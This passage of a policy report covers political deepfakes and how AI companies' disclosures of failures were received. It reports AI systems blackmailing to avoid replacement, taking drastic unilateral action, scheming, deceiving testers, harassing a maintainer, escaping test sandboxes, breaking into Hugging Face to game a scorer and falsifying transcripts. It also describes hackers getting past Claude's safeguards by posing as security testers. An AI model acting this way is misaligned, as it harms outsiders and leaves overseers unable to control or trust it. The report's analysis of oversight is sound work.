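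AB 2655 also relied on complaints and removal, so the choice of policy tool can't explain the different reception. In a commentary on the California laws, law professor Goldman (2024) objected that platforms would have to accept complaints from anyone.

| | California's AB 2655 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Deceptive content about elections and candidates | Intimate images published without consent |
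| Who can ask for removal | Anyone | The person shown, or someone acting for them |
| Can a label keep it online? | Yes | No |
| Deadline for platforms | 72 hours | 48 hours |

A fake nude picture harms the person in it whether or not viewers believe it, and whichever party that person supports. People can recognize this harm without deciding what counts as satire. The best-known campaigner for the law was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her when she was 14.

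Digital rights groups warned that the law's 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful posts without checking the complaints. Trump lent that concern some support when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The removal duty took effect only in May 2026, too late to help the women whose photographs Grok had sexualized the previous winter.

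### Altered images after Alex Pretti's death

On January 24, 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security said the agents fired in self-defence after Pretti approached them with a handgun. Bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone before agents tackled him, and showed an agent taking a gun from Pretti's holster, according to *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026).

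Someone put a frame from one of the grainy videos through an AI tool. The picture came out sharper, but one agent had no head and the object in Pretti's hand looked like a gun. Tony Thomas, a retired general, posted it in reply to statements by Trump administration officials about the shooting.

Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, displayed an AI-altered image of the scene in the Senate while condemning Pretti's killing. His office admitted the next day that staff had not noticed the alteration, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). AFP adds that the picture also led people to claim that Pretti was holding a weapon, so it served both sides. Pretti's sympathizers also spread a portrait of him that AI had made more flattering. The television channel MS NOW took it from the internet and broadcast it without realizing it had been altered, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced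 Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026).

This case looks more like an ordinary product failure than the others. Briceño thinks the picture may have come from a user who asked a tool to "enhance" a screenshot. When such a tool can't recover missing detail, it invents some. People had made the same mistake weeks earlier, when they asked Grok to reveal the face of the masked agent who killed another Minneapolis resident, Renee Good, and it produced a stranger's face. Developers could warn users that an enhanced picture is partly a guess, or refuse to enhance faces and hands in news footage.

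Google's tools helped with the correction. Briceño identified Gemini as the tool used by finding a SynthID watermark, an invisible mark that Google puts in pictures made or edited with its AI. The AI Incident Database's *Partisan online accounts* page therefore lists Google as the developer and various partisan accounts as the users. But a watermark doesn't show who made a picture or what they asked for, so outsiders still can't tell whether this was an accident.

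People also risked seeming to side with the agents if they told a friend that the picture was fake, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) explains.

The White House had caused a separate dispute two days before Pretti's death. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist and lawyer, in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version in which she was crying. When CBS News asked whether the second image was altered, the press office sent a link to a spokesman's post that called it a meme and said "the memes will continue".

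Google's detection tool was less helpful this time. It first indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later test identified the same picture as authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy to The Intercept (2026). Whatever Google thought of the post, it had a technical fault to investigate. The White House did not accept that the picture had done harm, so it had no similar reason to change anything. Noem had already published the original, so secrecy was hardly an obstacle to learning from the incident.

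### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people escape blame for real events by falsely calling real evidence fake, a benefit known as the *liar's dividend*. In September 2025, for example, Trump suggested that AI had made a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window, although his press office had already confirmed that the video was real. He added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened.

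Mere suspicion of a deepfake can be dangerous. At the end of 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill abroad, to show that he was recovering. Opponents called it a deepfake, and according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the allegation helped to provoke a failed coup a week later.

Schiff and colleagues measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. Most participants read about the scandal, but 3,467 people in two of the experiments watched a video instead.

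In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the evidence fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or accused opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows the change in support compared with no response, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

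| Evidence | Statement stressing uncertainty | Statement attacking opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

Political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either statement. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

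The statements did not significantly reduce trust in the media. Their effect on belief in the scandal is less clear. Most of the experiments found no effect, but in the last one participants answered a more direct question about whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent to 36 percent after the statement about uncertainty and to 35 percent after the attack on opponents.

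The remaining experiment, on 2,996 people, compared the statement about uncertainty with an apology and a plain denial. The statement won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but not significantly more than the denial. Some of the dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of lying. In another test, fact-checking could eliminate the gain, which suggests that quick corrections are worth the effort.

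The results for video are reassuring, but Schiff and colleagues finished before AI tools for making realistic video became widely available. The one significant result for video came just after an election and after more people had heard of deepfakes, so it is hard to know which mattered. By January 2026, people were widely dismissing real footage from Minneapolis as AI-generated, according to Thompson, Hsu and Myers in *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis*. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people film abuses, describes the altered Pretti picture as a tool for discrediting authentic evidence. Even so, reporters used verified videos from several angles to contradict the official account.

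Fake images can also harm honest people by making real images harder to believe. When Trump posted a real photograph of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's captured president, in handcuffs, fake pictures of the arrest had already reached much of the public. Thompson and colleagues report that journalists and social media users struggled to decide whether Trump's photograph was genuine.

The experiments concerned politicians, but the same tactic could affect whether a company discloses an incident. If the company can plausibly call a leaked recording fake, exposure would harm it less. In the disclosure model, H falls and hiding the incident becomes more attractive.

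### AI in the 2026 campaign

By then, politicians were using deepfakes openly. In 2025, Trump posted a deepfake of the Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries during talks over a government shutdown. Atherton also lists a video, reportedly posted by Trump, in which a "King Trump" in a fighter jet dumped excrement on protesters. Among Democrats, Newsom was the most prominent user and often mocked Trump with AI videos, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

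Some fakes attribute invented words to an opponent, but others are harder to classify. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an advertisement in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out his old social media posts. PolitiFact (2026) found that the posts were real but the footage was fake. The video carried a small mark disclosing the use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad*.

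The committee told critics that Democrats were panicking over Talarico's own words. KEYT quotes the opposing view, that watching a candidate read the posts "lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive. Both points have some force, because a voter who read the posts would learn the same facts but might judge them differently without the expression and tone the advertisers chose.

Republicans also used AI against one another. In January, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted a fake video portraying his primary opponent Wesley Hunt as a show dog, without disclosing that it was AI-generated (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the advertisements (Deck, 2026). A rule against them would now mainly affect Republicans, which will probably make agreement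 between the parties harder.

Democrats tried to use the advertisements against their makers. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reports that one of Talarico's own advertisements carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. The strategists want to know which advertisements win votes, which is a different question from whether they mislead people. Neither question can be answered from Republican losses, because the party did badly in many races for many possible reasons.

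### What election officials still lacked

Shortly before the midterms, researchers and policy experts met at Georgetown University to discuss AI and elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that there was still no federal law on the use of AI in elections, and that one speaker, Lia Merivaki, urged state and local governments to make their own rules. Another speaker, Isabel Linzer, described a large gap in communication between AI companies and election officials. Officials who need to trace a cloned voice in the days before a vote may therefore not know whom to contact.

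Detection had not improved enough either. Researchers at the Brennan Center, which studies voting and democracy, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even material they had made themselves. A company can train its chatbot to recognize pictures the chatbot made without deciding whether any of them is satire.

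## How companies' own reports of failure and misuse were received, 2025 to mid-2026

Cruise and Meta admitted what had happened only after other people had the evidence, so their cases can't show what happens to a company that discloses a problem first. In 2025 OpenAI explained how it had come to release a faulty model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published alarming results from its own tests and later a report on hackers who had used Claude. No court or regulator forced these disclosures. If critics punish candour, the disclosures should have hurt both companies and led them to tell the public less afterwards.

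### OpenAI's over-flattering model

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The chatbot began to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. A user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the explanation avoided the main problem. On May 2, 2025, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

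Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds more likely. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that kept flattery in check. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it now called the wrong decision.

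Users had already seen the flattery, so OpenAI could not have hidden it, but it could probably have kept quiet about the testers. That was the most embarrassing part of the account and one of the most useful, since any developer that trains on user ratings could make the same mistake. Willison (2025), who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", was delighted with the fuller second one and compared it to a good *post-mortem*, the written account of causes and remedies that engineers write after a system fails.

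OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Later that year it disclosed more about ChatGPT's faults, including the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations. By then the Raine family had sued the company, so the friendlier reception in May may have had little influence on these disclosures.

### Blackmail and whistleblowing in Anthropic's tests

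Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Willison noted that the card was 120 pages long, nearly three times as long as the one for an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic's researchers had put the model in invented situations to see what it would do under pressure. In one, it worked for a company and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. In other tests, the researchers gave it wide access to a computer, told it to take initiative, and let it discover serious wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic action, such as locking the users out or emailing the press and the police.

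Anthropic attached several caveats to the blackmail finding. It had designed the scenario so that the model's only alternative was to accept its replacement, and the model preferred to plead with managers when it could. The company saw no sign of such behaviour in ordinary use. It also published findings that a company worried only about its image would have left out. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so readily. Early versions were also too willing to follow harmful instructions, and while fixing this Anthropic restored a dataset it had accidentally left out of training.

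The whistleblowing caused the most anger among developers. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote on X that the model would contact regulators or the press if it thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial. In replies collected by VentureBeat, one developer asked in capital letters whether Anthropic's staff had lost their minds, and another said the episode made people root for OpenAI. Many mistook the test result for a product feature, as VentureBeat did before correcting its article. Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context, and explained that the behaviour appeared only with unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools.

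Customers had a fair reason to worry, because an agent with incomplete information could report an innocent person, as Anthropic had warned in the system card. But preferring OpenAI made sense only if its models would have behaved better in the same tests, and the critics offered no evidence of that.

Anthropic continued the research with a study that included other companies' models, and reported that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. About a year after the first results, David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had attacked Google over Gemini's pictures, called the blackmail research irresponsible. He says in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers revised their instructions more than 200 times to get a headline, and that blackmail was the only logical result of the setup.

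Anthropic had itself published something close to the second point, so Sacks was partly using the company's own disclosure against it. The first point is a good reason not to treat the results as an estimate of how often models blackmail people. The research can still be useful, just as deliberate crash tests are useful without measuring how often cars crash.

### The hacking campaign that used Claude

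Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on November 13, 2025. In mid-September, the company had detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, a small number of which they broke into. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got Claude to help by telling it that the work was legitimate security testing, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Over ten days, the company traced the campaign, closed accounts, and notified victims and the authorities.

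Security specialists mostly objected to what Anthropic's report left out. Investigators of a break-in usually publish *indicators of compromise*, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, but Anthropic published none. Other organizations therefore could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) points out. The Stack contrasted this with an October report by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators for another suspected Chinese group that used AI. A security researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* called Anthropic's report a marketing stunt.

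In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded that the company had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said it did not want to give them to the general public. Sharing them this way probably helped some of the most likely targets, but it did not help a small manufacturer outside those circles or an academic who wanted to check the claims.

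Klein also made the attack sound less autonomous than the announcement had. People had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved to the next stage. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. This account is compatible with the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, but it suggests more human involvement than Anthropic's phrase "without substantial human intervention".

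The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error about the attack's speed. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic clearly labelled the correction, but the error had exaggerated the attack in the way the critics suspected.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. She also wanted to know where the model had failed and how often people had stepped in, because defenders would learn more from those details. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the security training organization SANS, Lee took the report as evidence that existing defences were out of date.

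### What politicians took the report to prove

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by calling for the government to intervene, according to Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted *regulatory capture* were manipulating him. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to suit a company, in this case by making them too costly for its competitors. LeCun thought Anthropic wanted regulation to eliminate open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta had released such models, so it also had a commercial interest in the argument.

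In a letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) accepted the report's findings and acknowledged the company's "central role" in stopping the hackers. At the December hearing, people drew many conclusions from the same report (transcript in House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

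| Who | What they used the report to argue |
|---|---|
| Chris Murphy (Democrat) | The government must regulate AI |
| Yann LeCun (Meta) | Anthropic is frightening people to get rid of open models |
| Josh Brecheen (Republican) | Agencies must protect their networks and share warnings faster |
| Seth Magaziner (Democrat) | President Trump should not let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China |
| Bennie Thompson (Democrat) | The administration was wrong to shed staff at CISA |

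The hearing still produced some safety lessons. Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, answered that the hackers had hidden their location and split the job into tasks that each looked harmless. Other AI companies could conclude that they need to look for patterns across many requests. Magaziner suggested flagging anyone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a system, but that would also flag defenders, who ask for the same thing.

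Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked Anthropic for its report. Democrats criticized Trump much more than they criticized the company. Anthropic received questions and a good deal of ridicule for its disclosure, but Congress did not punish the company.

Anthropic had promised to publish misuse reports regularly. It had already issued one in August 2025, and its September 2026 report covered dozens of groups. The criticism evidently did not stop the company from disclosing misuse, though covering more groups does not necessarily give outsiders more to check.

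### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

In October 2025, a month before the hacking report appeared, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

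The two sides had other quarrels. Amodei had once likened Trump to a feudal warlord, and he wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, according to Fortune (2025).

Relations between Anthropic and the government broke down in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. CyberScoop reported that House members at a closed briefing that year asked how the designation was affecting federal use of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

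Anthropic later withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Ingram, a journalist, compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, but in Ingram's version the townsfolk had set up a wolf department and turned it on the boy. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Sacks was repeating the charge of regulatory capture.

It is hard to say how much this conflict changed the way people read Anthropic's reports. House Republicans accepted the hacking report just weeks after Sacks's accusation, so party loyalty did not determine its reception. The complaint about missing indicators would have been just as strong without the conflict. The conflict probably mattered most to people who could not judge the technical claims and had to decide whether to trust the company.

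### How strong the charge of self-interest is

The charge is worth taking seriously, because a company that reports on itself decides which tests to run, which results to publish and when. Anthropic favours regulation, and a large company can more easily afford to comply than a start-up can. Anthropic's November report was also partly an advertisement, since the company argued in it that defenders would need Claude to stop the kind of attacks it had made possible. Anthropic added that the case probably reflected how other leading models behave, but conceded that it could see only how people used its own.

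The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, objects more broadly that researchers who look for signs of AI acting on its own have an incentive to find them, because alarming results attract attention and funding. It says few of these researchers try as hard to measure what limits AI. In the group's view, the apparent autonomy disappears once outsiders can see the exact instructions behind a test.

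However, Anthropic also had self-interested reasons not to publish these reports, which told potential customers that its model might report them to the police and that hackers had got past its safeguards. Some evidence also suggests that its warnings are more than marketing. According to Techdirt, an engineer in a recorded internal Microsoft meeting asked whether Mythos lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager said yes. The manager was not speaking for publication and had little reason to flatter Anthropic. The answer supports Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it can't confirm what happened in the 2025 hacking campaign.

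A company's motive for publishing a report doesn't show whether the report is true. Outsiders could judge that better if companies published the instructions they used in a test, the number of setups they tried before getting the result, and the technical traces of an attack. If publishing the traces would help attackers, an independent investigator could examine them in private.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

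In February 2026 people argued in much the same way about an event that no AI company had reported. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the code because the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of gatekeeping.

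At first nobody knew who ran the agent or whether that person had ordered the post. Shambaugh argued in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this made little difference, because targeted harassment had become easy and hard to trace either way. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. 404 Media was more sceptical and warned that people were overhyping such agents. Ars Technica withdrew its article on the dispute, which contained quotations made up by AI, after Shambaugh pointed out that he had never written them.

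The Internet Governance Project treated the story as part of a public relations campaign by Anthropic, largely because a *Wall Street Journal* article about it had a big picture of Amodei. The group asked what connection Shambaugh had to the company and whether he was part of an experiment. Nothing in Shambaugh's account suggests a connection. Some of the group's other questions were good, such as whether a person had told the agent how to react to a rejection.

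The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he apologized and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. Outsiders can't easily check his account. Slashdot reported that Shambaugh saw a 5 percent chance that a human had been posing as an AI. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had acted on its personality file, which both the agent and the operator could edit.

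Shambaugh is right that the harm to him was the same in every version, but preventing a repeat requires knowing which version is true. If the operator ordered the attack, the best remedy may be to make operators traceable. If the personality file led to it, developers could stop agents from rewriting such files without approval. People who have already decided that the story is Anthropic's publicity, or that it proves Amodei right, have little reason to find out what happened.

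The dispute is also relevant to Sacks's remark that nobody had seen the blackmail behaviour outside a laboratory. The agent did not blackmail Shambaugh, but it tried to shame him into accepting its code, which is similar enough to make the laboratory tests seem less far-fetched. They seemed even less so after July 2026, when companies' own agents broke into other firms' systems.

### What rival laboratories published

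When the blackmail results appeared, Google and OpenAI were publishing less than Anthropic about some of their new models. Fortune (2025) reported that both had drawn criticism for late or missing model cards. But in December 2024 OpenAI had published Apollo's finding that its o1 model sometimes schemed against its developers in invented situations, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of testing the other's models. OpenAI's October 2025 report on misuse also gave defenders a mapping of hackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, which Anthropic's November report lacked.

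Even so, Anthropic's model may have been no safer than it looked beside the others. Apollo found that the early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, so that comparison does not apply to the released version. A fair ranking would require running the same tests on the finished models.

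Nobody seems to have published a count of AI companies' voluntary disclosures over time, so we can't tell whether the industry as a whole became more or less open after these disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing. A smaller company might have read the replies to Bowman's post and decided not to release its test results, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

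## The AI agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The disclosures of 2025 mostly concerned invented situations or other people's misuse of a model. In 2026, one company's own agents harmed an outsider without being told to, and within days Anthropic found that its models had done something similar. Both companies could expect lawsuits, hostile hearings and ridicule, so their disclosures are unusually good evidence on whether a political fight makes AI companies hide what they know.

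### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but as Willison noted, the company did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI later described the following days in its technical report. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21.

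| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| July 16 | An unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The agents were OpenAI's |
| July 28 and 29 | Hugging Face published its post-mortem, and OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff told a security conference that the trouble had begun in May |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem, and two outside research groups published a 91-page report |

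In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion unprecedented and outlined what the models had done, but did not explain how its own controls had failed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from it. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, saying the investigation was still going on.

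Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins criticises OpenAI's statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

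OpenAI promised on July 24 to publish a technical report. It also contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) covered.

OpenAI's quick admission is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI's involvement was almost certain to come out, and silence would probably have delayed that by only a few days.

### What the post-mortem revealed and left out

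OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May a team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, other staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

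The leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know of the message board, though the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI conceded in the blog post accompanying the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but it left the June 27 decision out of the post's timeline, so readers have to open the full report to find it.

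Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's shorter one, which includes lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. These matter because Anthropic concluded that the wording of its own instructions may have contributed to its intrusions. Without seeing OpenAI's instructions, other developers can't tell whether they have been making a similar mistake.

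OpenAI also withheld the name of "Organization 1", a company whose service the agents had used to store files. Withholding it may have been a reasonable way to protect a victim. OpenAI had not finished reviewing why its staff hadn't responded sooner. Other companies could probably learn more from that review than from the technical details, because their staff may misjudge warnings in the same way, even though their software will differ from OpenAI's.

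### An outside investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but they spent six days there and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they noted in a draft that the earlier set had gaps.

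In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR later reported that the agents could already produce the answers. About 700 agents took part, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. A developer who believed OpenAI's explanation might think it enough to keep answers off the internet, but that would not have removed the reason for this attack.

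The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Air crash investigators do not face this problem with flight recorders, but companies that investigate AI agents may need records that the agents cannot reach.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and excluded the earlier episodes during training, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

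METR disclosed in a footnote that its staff knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But unlike the NTSB, which doesn't need an invitation to investigate a plane crash, an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a stake in how the company feels about the report.

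Even so, METR was more independent than the law firm that Cruise hired, and its report is a useful precedent because it shows that a company can open sensitive records to outsiders within weeks of an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since urged companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

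### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents because of OpenAI's admission. According to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began its search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, when it saw signs that models had reached the internet. By the next day it had found intrusions into three organizations. On July 27 it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the organizations, except for one that it still had not reached when it told the public on July 30.

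The search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them led to the intrusions, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, recognized that the system was real, and continued.

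One company disclosed a safety failure, and a competitor learned from it, searched for the same problem and found it. At least two organizations then heard about intrusions they had not noticed and could begin to repair the damage. Two outside testers also reported incidents on August 4. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

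Anthropic was much less likely than OpenAI to be found out, because neither of the organizations its models reached had detected them. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. But disclosure was also less damaging for Anthropic, because by July 30 OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity and Anthropic could present itself as the company that had gone looking for intrusions. It ended its statement with a list of differences between the two cases, most of them in its own favour.

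Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture" and would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. At first it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also described two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

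### What the companies changed

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cites experts who said the intrusions came from preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Both companies have since changed how they run tests, and others can copy most of the changes.

| What went wrong | What the companies did | Who else could use the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Agents looked for ways around tasks they could not complete | OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help. Anthropic asks testers to check that each task is solvable | Anyone who designs tests for agents |
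| A test had internet access that nobody knew about | Anthropic asks testers to check the connection before every test and tell the model what it must not do | Testing firms and government institutes |
| No adequate monitoring during the tests | OpenAI now monitors the agents' reasoning and alerts staff. Anthropic's system can also block an action and end the task | Other AI developers, and companies that let agents use their systems |
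| Staff saw warnings, but the right people did not hear of them | OpenAI is writing rules on who must be told and who can stop a test | Any organization that runs agents |
| Agents found unknown flaws in another company's software | OpenAI reported the flaws to the supplier | The supplier's other customers |

Kahn (2026) argues in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that all companies using AI agents should rethink how they secure them. The easiest lesson to apply is probably to remove impossible tasks from tests, because testers can do this without understanding why a model behaves badly when given one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

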